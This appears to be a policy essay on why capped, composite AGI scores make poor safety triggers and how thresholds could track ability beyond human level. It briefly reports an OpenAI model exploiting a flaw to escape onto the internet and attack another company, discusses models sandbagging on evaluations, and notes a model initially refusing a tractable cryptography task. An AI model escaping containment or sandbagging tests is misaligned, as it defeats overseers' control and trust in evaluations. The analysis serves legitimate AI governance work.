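Removing the cap wouldn't fix the trigger, because a harmless strength could then push the total over the threshold. For example, a calculator could trigger a safety review just by being very fast.

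### What happens after a system reaches 100

Suppose a system scores 100%, and its reviewers find that it knows roughly as much about network security as a competent professional. The government requires safeguards for that level of knowledge. A year later, its successor also scores 100% but can break into networks that the best specialists can't. If the law covers every new system above 85%, reviewers will examine the successor, but the score gives them no reason to apply stricter rules. If the law applies only when a developer's score rises or first crosses the threshold, reviewers won't examine the successor.

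Adding more thresholds doesn't let a capped score detect danger beyond the human level. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project require developers to report a capability well before the risk becomes unacceptable, with a significant buffer before the level that triggers a pause. On a capped score, the reporting and pause levels both have to be at or below 100. If a risk becomes unacceptable only when a system is far better than an educated adult, any pause threshold on the scale will stop systems that are still acceptable, and it can't distinguish them from later ones that aren't.

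The score for a single domain can reach its cap much sooner. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics in August 2025, so a trigger set at full marks would have gone off then. It couldn't have gone off again in 2026, when AI systems moved on to proving research results and finding flaws in cryptography.

### Why danger doesn't follow the total

Some harms need one very strong ability, and others need several abilities together. Suppose one harm requires five times human performance in domain A, while another requires human-level performance in domains B, C and D. With ten equally weighted domains and the smooth cap, four systems compare as follows:

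| Performance in the ten domains | Capped total | Harm that needs A at 5 | Harm that needs B, C and D at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 5, the rest at 0 | 10 | Possible | Not possible |
| B, C and D at 1, the rest at 0 | 30 | Not possible | Possible |
| All at 1 except B, which is at 0 | 90 | Not possible | Not possible |
| All at 1 | 100 | Not possible | Possible |

The system that scores 90 can't cause either harm, while the systems that score 10 and 30 can each cause one. The first harm depends only on a system's ability in A, and the second only on its weakest ability among B, C and D. The total adds up the shortfalls in all ten domains, most of which are irrelevant to either harm.

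Real systems are less extreme because their abilities depend on one another. An AI that couldn't read, for instance, would be bad at hacking. But the extreme example shows why a regulator needs to know which abilities a harm requires before deciding what to measure.

According to Coey's *On Jaggedness*, worst-case performance matters when a single mistake can do irreversible harm, as with a chatbot that talks to vulnerable people. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as when people direct an AI at a single valuable task. An attacker who can keep trying usually needs only one success. A score built from shortfalls mainly shows where a system is weak, so it is better for judging reliability than for judging what an attacker might achieve.

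### Seven kinds of AI that matter strategically

Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer the AGI Score as a measure of danger. They list seven kinds of strategically relevant AI, with AGI as only one of them, and write that some can arrive before or after AGI. As Hendrycks and colleagues define them:

- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can design and carry out complex cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids.
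- **Self-sustaining AI** can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **AGI** is human-level AI, the kind that the score measures.
- **Recursive AI** can do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI, without human input.
- **Superintelligence** greatly exceeds human mental performance in virtually every domain of interest.
- **Replacement AI** does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete.

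Of the seven kinds of AI, only AGI corresponds to a particular score, 100. A superintelligence with no remaining weaknesses would also score 100. Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI depend on what a system can do in one field, so either could score much lower. Replacement AI also requires physical skills and low costs, which the AGI Score doesn't measure.

Self-Sustaining AI and Recursive AI are harder to classify. Both involve long projects, which a system that forgets everything it learns might struggle with, so a zero for memory storage could be evidence of lower risk. But an AI might compensate with written notes or a very large working memory, and it could do a lot of AI research without doing all of it. METR considers it possible that systems short of AGI will substantially automate AI research and development, which could speed up everything else on the list.

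Other authors also separate danger from general ability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however it is defined, which is why several AI companies base their safeguards on specific capabilities. *Humanitas ex machina*, a blog essay, points out that a system could also reach human level without being dangerous, at least in the view of companies trying to build AGI, since they believe that AI beyond human level can be safe.

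### Would the first fully human-level system already be far ahead of people?

A trigger set at 100 on a capped score may not leave time to prepare, because a system that reaches 100 is unlikely to be only about as able as a person. Grace (2015) explains why in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, most will have passed human level by the time the slowest reaches it. The first system with every human skill would then be what people usually think of as extremely superhuman, compared with an ordinary person.

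A simple model shows how large the lead could be. Suppose a skill reaches human level in year t and then doubles every d years, and the slowest skill reaches human level in year T. By then, the faster skill is at

2^((T − t)/d)

times human level. With t = 2025, T = 2028 and a doubling every year, that is 8 times human level. With a doubling every six months, it is 64 times. If the slowest skill had caught up by 2026, the figures would be 2 and 4.

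The argument doesn't require the skills to be fully independent. Earlier studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues found that many AI abilities rise together as training uses more computing power. Skills that rise together can still pass human level years apart because they start from different levels. The argument depends on how long these gaps are compared with the rate of improvement.

The faster skills also have to keep improving after they pass human level, which requires room to improve, and there is far more of that in arithmetic than in recognising letters, where there is almost none. Their progress also must not stall while the slowest skill catches up. Hendrycks and colleagues' engine analogy, in which the weakest part limits the whole, suggests that it might stall.

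AI progress hasn't stalled, at least in mathematics, where AI went from high-school competitions to research problems in about a year. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, still lists continual learning among the things deployed models lack. But some of its other examples are already out of date. It cites scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and ten models now score at least 89%. If other weaknesses can disappear that quickly, the gaps that Grace's argument relies on would be shorter.

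Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI capabilities will probably stay extremely uneven. *The Shape of AI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, goes further and suggests that very capable AI may never fully overlap with human tasks, partly because it can't learn permanently from experience. If so, no system will ever reach a score of 100, and a trigger set there will never go off.

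The AI Impacts reference page *Human-Level AI* (2014, last updated 2022) makes the same argument as Grace and warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. It also discusses a definition that counts a system as human-level once it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and lacks others. According to the page, people usually avoid this definition because it is hard to make meaningful. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but that doesn't make the microscope superhuman in any interesting sense.

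### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Cryptography is a recent test case because AI systems found flaws there that people had missed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message or website is genuine). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

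The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

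Anthropic describes the work as "at the level of top experts". A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls the HAWK attack very meaningful, but says that it extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. It also notes that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind this kind of cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The HAWK result therefore shows an ability far beyond an educated adult's, but it doesn't show that the model is better than the best specialists would be if they spent enough time on the problem.

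Very few educated adults could attack HAWK, so an educated adult is the wrong reference for this ability. The AGI Score has no item for cryptography, so finding the HAWK attack couldn't have earned Mythos Preview any points.

Anthropic's second result shows that even a direct test can miss an ability. Researchers asked the model to improve attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model treated improvement as impossible and wouldn't work on the problem. After a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas, it found a way to make the best attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack remains completely impractical and doesn't affect the full cipher. An evaluator who had asked only once would have concluded that the model couldn't improve the attack.

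The findings announced in December are more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies now intend to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

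The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how far the models are ahead of human experts. The statement says the companies found the weaknesses by testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which they do partly to give defenders time to act. These tests measured this ability directly and didn't depend on how the models compared with an educated adult in other domains.

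In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A weakness in vision or memory couldn't have lowered Astra's result the way it would have lowered a composite score.

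### What the best models still get wrong

GPT-6 Astra also makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested it and 17 other models on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all four questions in a family right four times in a row.

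GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% of its answers right, but it would pass this stricter test on only 83.4% of the families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would pass on 92.4%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its result on the stricter test by 42.4 percentage points for mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points for vision.

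People and models also do badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, their accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a similar reversal on other benchmarks. It uses four indices instead of one because a single number can't rank people above models on some tests and below them on others.

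Two features of the exam make the models look worse than they would on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, and their stricter test requires 16 correct answers in a row. The human score comes from four people who tried one question from each family only once. They got 90.8% right, even after the researchers had removed questions that more than one of them missed. The five best models scored higher on a single attempt. The exam is good evidence of where models are weak, but it doesn't show that the best ones are worse than people at simple tasks overall.

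Astra's results show that a model can reach a critical level in cybersecurity while still making elementary visual mistakes. Without Astra's AGI Score, nobody can tell whether an 85% trigger would have missed it. Kelly and colleagues' questions also don't test long-term memory, because the models answer each one separately.

### When a capped trigger could still be useful

A capped score could serve as an early warning if the threshold were well below 100. A trigger at 50 would not have gone off for GPT-4, which scored 27, but would have for GPT-5, which scored 57. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eleven months before Anthropic published the HAWK attack. If more computing power raises many abilities together, a higher total could be a sign that dangerous abilities are coming too, even if the score doesn't measure them.

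Two scores are far too few to support this. A trigger at 50 is easy to pick in hindsight, and one at 60 would not have gone off for GPT-5. GPT-5's score also came out two months after the model, so the warning would have come before release only if OpenAI had run the test itself.

To find out whether the trigger would give early warning, researchers would need AGI Scores for many systems and separate tests of dangerous abilities on the same systems. They could then count how many systems became dangerous before reaching the threshold, how many reached it without being dangerous, and how much time the warning gave. The sample should include specialised systems, which the trigger is most likely to miss, because a model built only for biology research might have a dangerous ability but a very low total score. If the trigger worked only for general-purpose systems, a regulator would need another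 one for specialised systems.

Requiring a system to meet more conditions can delay a warning. *From Checklists to Clusters* proposes tiers that combine the breadth of a system's abilities with their stability. In the lowest tier, developers would owe quarterly assessments and transparency reports once a system scored above 60% on a weighted measure of breadth and above 0.75 on a measure of stability, though these numbers are only templates. Because both conditions must be met, a system with a dangerous ability and an unstable profile could fall outside even this tier. It would be more likely to trigger an early warning if either condition were enough.

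A capped score might also show when AI could replace people across a wide range of work. A cap suits this purpose better because most jobs combine several abilities. An assistant who writes well but forgets every instruction overnight is hard to employ, and writing even better wouldn't fix that. A score near 100 would mean few such gaps remained.

Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues say their score isn't a direct predictor of automation. To use it as one, researchers would have to show that systems with higher scores can do more real work, and that the score predicts this better than simpler measures do. Margondai and colleagues bring together some of the data they could use. On GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as at least as good as an expert's in just under half of cases. On RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, the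 top agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. These results predate the 2026 models, so a new study would have to repeat the tests.

Researchers would also need to measure cost and reliability. AI Impacts distinguishes an AI that can do a person's work at any price from one that can do it for what a person would cost, and only the second is likely to replace many workers. The AGI Score doesn't measure cost or show whether a system can succeed many times in a row, which an employer would want to know before leaving it to work alone.

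## How can safety thresholds keep track of ability beyond the human level?

No company policy, contract or law appears to use a composite AGI score as a trigger. AI companies set their safety thresholds on specific dangerous abilities such as hacking, so poor vision can't keep a model below a hacking threshold. But the scales for these abilities also have a top step, and two models with very different abilities can both reach it.

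### What lies above OpenAI's top step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified those safeguards.

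| Ability | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
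| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or makes AI progress five times as fast for several months |

People have a different role in each row. In biology, the model helps a novice or expert, and OpenAI compares what a novice can do using the model with what the same novice could do using the tools of 2021. The cybersecurity thresholds describe targets and what the model can do to them, with no human reference. For self-improvement, OpenAI compares the model with its own staff and with its own pace in 2024.

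A threshold that describes a target can be set far above the level of an educated adult, or of most experts. Few security specialists could find flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. OpenAI's cybersecurity scale therefore extends well beyond the AGI Score's cap, but its highest level is Critical.

OpenAI's models have already reached that step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A successor that can break into ten times as many systems will also be rated Critical.

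This tie is less of a problem than a tie at 100 on a capped score. OpenAI has to judge each model's safeguards against the harm that model could cause, so it can demand more for a stronger model, but there is no further threshold at which it must. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to change the framework to better reflect the abilities of future models.

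It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In July an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. Both readings are possible because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many".

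The word "superhuman" in the self-improvement row is even less clear, because models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should give a criterion if it means more than this. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity abilities before its release, but none tested its capacity for self-improvement. The essay recommends that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

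The alternative condition, a fivefold speed-up, is easier to measure but would be met late. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks instead of about twenty. The speed-up also has to last several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI would have made twenty months of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the condition.

### Other company policies, a contract and a bill

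Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds by type of harm. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the lower threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. For biological and similar weapons, the thresholds rose from helping people with basic technical training to helping state programmes that already have expert teams. That version had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

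The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its highest threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost. Its cyber and biological thresholds depended on how much additional severe harm a model could help people cause.

Accelerating AI progress and doing the work of a whole research team are both beyond any individual's ability. But these policies had no further steps for a model that sped up research a hundredfold or could replace every team in the company at once.

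OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had a trigger based on AGI. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions, lists $100 billion in profits as one proposed criterion for AGI, and the press reported in 2024 that the two companies had adopted it. Profit has no maximum and isn't defined relative to human performance, but it measures business success, so a company could earn $100 billion from a harmless model or build a dangerous one at a loss.

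In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights and payments depended on the result. Under the terms the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

Aguilera Briones describes a problem in which the party that defines AGI also decides when it has arrived. He proposes that anyone relying on a definition ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may change it. The expert panel would have settled only who certifies the result, and its members would still have needed a definition to apply.

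The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human mental performance across most domains. The system must also be able to work on its own for long periods, and potentially to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that only matches people would meet the bill's performance requirement for superintelligence, and the definition has no higher level.

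On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would apply above human level. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

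Any such limit needs a measure that keeps working above human level. Evaluators have four main options: stronger human references, quantities with no natural maximum, unsolved problems, and contests between systems.

### Comparing systems with experts

The simplest way to raise the ceiling is to compare AI with an expert instead of an educated adult, then with the best expert and then with a team. In an example METR gives from biological and chemical weapons, judges compared step-by-step plans by AI models with plans by experts with PhDs, and rated the best models' plans superior 72% of the time.

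That result gives information that a comparison with an educated adult couldn't, since hardly any educated adult can write such a plan. But a win rate can't exceed 100%, so a model whose plans are slightly better every time gets the same rate as one whose plans are far better. The win rate also depends on how good the plans look to judges, and finding out whether a plan works would mean making the weapon.

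Comparing the system with a team of experts would raise the ceiling again, but it would cost more. The evaluator has to pay the team to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and has to choose the team's size and time limit. "Better than ten experts with a week" is a very different standard from "better than a hundred experts with a year". Once a system beats the strongest team the evaluator can afford, this method can't measure further improvement.

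### Perplexity has no human reference

OpenAI wants the industry to use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction underlies most other progress in AI. He wants developers to agree on common limits and pass them only when they understand their models' behaviour well enough.

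To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives a model a text in small pieces called tokens. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of 1.39. With a probability of 1/2, the figures are 2 and 0.69. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

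Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These must be log-perplexities, since perplexity can't be below 1.

The scale has no pass mark at human level, so scores can keep improving beyond it. They can't improve forever, because some text is unpredictable, such as a stranger's phone number. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is. A model's score may stop improving once it has learned everything predictable in the test text, even if its other abilities are still growing.

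The bigger problem is that much of AI progress doesn't affect perplexity. The proposed measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The model learns to solve problems, use tools and follow instructions later, in post-training. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The capped AGI Score rose from 27 to 57 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a limit on perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

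In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much such a limit would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. The formula predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall.

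If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by roughly half at most. He gives a range of 35% to 75% for the share of progress that would continue. That share might be higher because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Developers might also be able to cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. The score also depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

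Altman and Brockman want limits set relative to human ability. Perplexity alone isn't enough for this, because someone would have to work out how far above human ability each score is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, but a safety team would have to test it directly.

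For dangerous abilities, time and cost are more useful quantities than perplexity. OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up in AI research is already measured in time, and the company could add thresholds at tenfold and fiftyfold without changing the method. But these ratios can't be calculated for tasks that no person can do, because there is no human time to divide by.

### Problems that nobody has solved

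An evaluator can also give a system a problem that no person has solved, as long as someone can check the answer. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, requires a model to exploit flaws that nobody knew about. The evaluator doesn't need to know where a flaw is, because they can run the model's attack on an isolated copy of the target and see whether it gains access.

Astra passed such a test, which shows that it can do more than repeat known attacks. This kind of success is hard to fake and, for that one target, hard to dispute. Mathematical proofs have the same advantage because software can check each step.

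But an unsolved problem isn't necessarily beyond human ability. Perhaps nobody tried very hard to solve it, which may also explain the HAWK attack. A model's failure is even harder to interpret. It might fail to find a flaw because it lacks the skill, because the tester asked only once, or because the system has no flaw of that kind.

Unsolved problems also make a poor scale. If one model breaks into a bank's software and another into a power station's, evaluators have no obvious way to decide which did better. Once the owner repairs the flaw, later models can take the same test only if an evaluator has kept the old version of the software. Even then, if details of the attack have become public, those models may have learned it from their training data.

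### Contests between systems

When people are no longer useful opponents, systems can play one another. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year, its successor AlphaGo Zero played the version that had beaten him and won 100 games out of 100. Both programs would have counted as better than a champion if they had been measured only against people.

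The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, turns such results into a scale. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of games. A record of 100 wins and no losses suggests a true win rate of at least 97%, which corresponds to a lead of at least 600 points. The same record would also fit a lead of 6,000 points, because the score reaches its ceiling when one side wins every game. To measure a large lead, an evaluator needs opponents of intermediate strength, each of which wins some games and loses others against its neighbours. The total lead is the sum of the gaps between neighbours.

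Adding rating gaps works only if strength is consistent across opponents, and sometimes it isn't. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, by steering KataGo into positions it misjudges. The program won nearly every game against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the program. A chain of ratings through that program would have ranked the amateurs above KataGo.

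Outside games, the result depends even more on the opponent. An evaluator could have one AI attack a network while another defends it, but a high win rate for the attacker might only mean that the defender was poor. If both improve at the same rate, the attacker's win rate stays flat while its ability to break into ordinary networks keeps growing. Testing each new attacker against the same defender would show that growth, but only until the attacker won every time.

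### When nobody can write the answer key

For most abilities, an evaluator still needs questions with known answers, and only people who can solve hard questions can usually write them. Esposito and Zhang describe how test results get less reliable as these people become scarce. In their model,

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

where B is the test's validity. B falls as systems improve and more questions become too easy for them, or if developers or their models have already seen the questions. When B is half as large, the noise is twice as large. If random error was two points, it becomes four, and a three-point difference between two models no longer means much.

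Their model leaves out a further problem, possible errors in the answer key. Suppose experts write 100 questions and get ten of the answers wrong. A system that gives the same answers as the experts, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while one that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Errors in the key can therefore lower a system's score when it surpasses the experts, whereas a cap only stops the score from rising.

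Other experts can catch such mistakes in ordinary questions, but at the limit of human ability they may be unable to tell a correction from an error. The evaluator could ask the system to explain its answers, but the result would then depend partly on how persuasive the system is.

Test writers can set questions they couldn't solve themselves if creating a question from its answer is easier than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can choose two very large prime numbers and multiply them. Recovering the primes from the product may be impossible for the person who set the question, but checking an answer takes one multiplication. Similarly, a security team can plant flaws in a program and see whether a model finds them. But the team can only plant kinds of flaws that people can think of, so the test is a poor measure of a system that finds new kinds.

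Computers can also check some answers that people can't produce, including proofs, working exploits and faster programs. There is no comparable check for political strategy, persuasion or judgement about which research to pursue. Checking an answer in biology requires an experiment, which may take months and, for the abilities that worry regulators most, would mean making something dangerous. Evaluators can therefore track ability beyond the human level much more easily in cybersecurity than in biological weapons.

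Funding is another obstacle, because everyone benefits from a reliable test but the company that makes it receives only part of that benefit. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private companies will spend too little on tests. They recommend public funding, independent governance and protected pools of questions that their owners keep renewing. Secrecy would keep the questions out of training data and funding would pay for more experts, but neither would help with questions that no expert can answer.

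### A two-part rule as an illustration

A regulator can track generality and danger with separate conditions, so that the score for one doesn't affect the other. The rule below is an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary:

- **Generality.** A system needs a broad review once the weakest of its ten domains reaches 0.8 of human level.
- **Danger.** In each domain on a list of dangerous ones, a system needs a new review when its uncapped result reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on times the level of a competent professional.

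For a result p of at least 1, the number of danger steps a system has passed is 1 plus the whole-number part of log₂ p. This is close to the clipped log-ratio score, but without the limit at 3.

Two of the systems that tied at 90 on the capped total illustrate the rule. Suppose one of the ten domains is breaking into computer networks, human level there means the skill of a competent professional, and the jagged system scored its zero in another domain.

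| | Nine domains at 5, one at 0 | All ten at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped total | 90 | 90 |
| Weakest domain | 0 | 0.9 |
| Broad review | No | Yes |
| Result in breaking into networks | 5 | 0.9 |
| Danger steps passed | Three, at 1, 2 and 4 | None |

If the jagged system became ten times better at breaking into networks, its result would rise from 5 to 50 and pass three more steps, at 8, 16 and 32, but its capped total would stay at 90. The system at 0.9 would need its first danger review after a modest improvement. The rule therefore avoids both failures of a capped trigger, because a weakness can't delay danger reviews and the reviews don't stop at human level.

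A threshold such as "five times a professional's performance" is difficult to apply because the regulator needs a quantity that makes the ratio meaningful. Time is one candidate. If a professional takes ten days to break into a test network and the system takes two, the system scores 5. Counting the flaws it finds would work less well, because a test network contains a limited number of them. The ratio is also undefined if the system breaks into networks that no professional can, so the rule would need an extra condition for those networks.

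Starting at 1 may also be too late. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping novices, which a system could do while knowing less than an expert. The system at 0.9 in everything might already be dangerous in this way, yet it passes no danger step. The regulator would have to choose each domain's starting point by studying the harm, and might set biology's at 0.5 or lower.

The list would also have to include combinations, such as the lowest score among domains B, C and D for a harm that requires all three. The danger reviews would completely miss any ability left off the list, whereas a broad composite score might partly reflect it.

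If abilities double every six months, each leading developer would need two reviews a year for every listed domain, or six for three domains. Larger steps would reduce the work but let a system improve more between reviews. A regulator could save effort by having developers report results at every doubling but requiring a full review only at every second one.

The generality condition is sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system's true score is 0.85 in all ten domains, and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten results will be about 0.077 too low on average, so the weakest domain will appear to score about 0.77 and the system will usually miss the broad review. Averaging the two or three weakest domains would reduce this error, but it would also allow slightly better results to mask a serious gap.

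As with an 85% trigger, developers could avoid the broad review by leaving out sound, but the danger reviews would still apply. A model could avoid those reviews by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability during a test. OpenAI's framework allows for this by using a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. That bound is hard to choose for abilities beyond the human level, because human performance can't be used to estimate how much better the model could have done.
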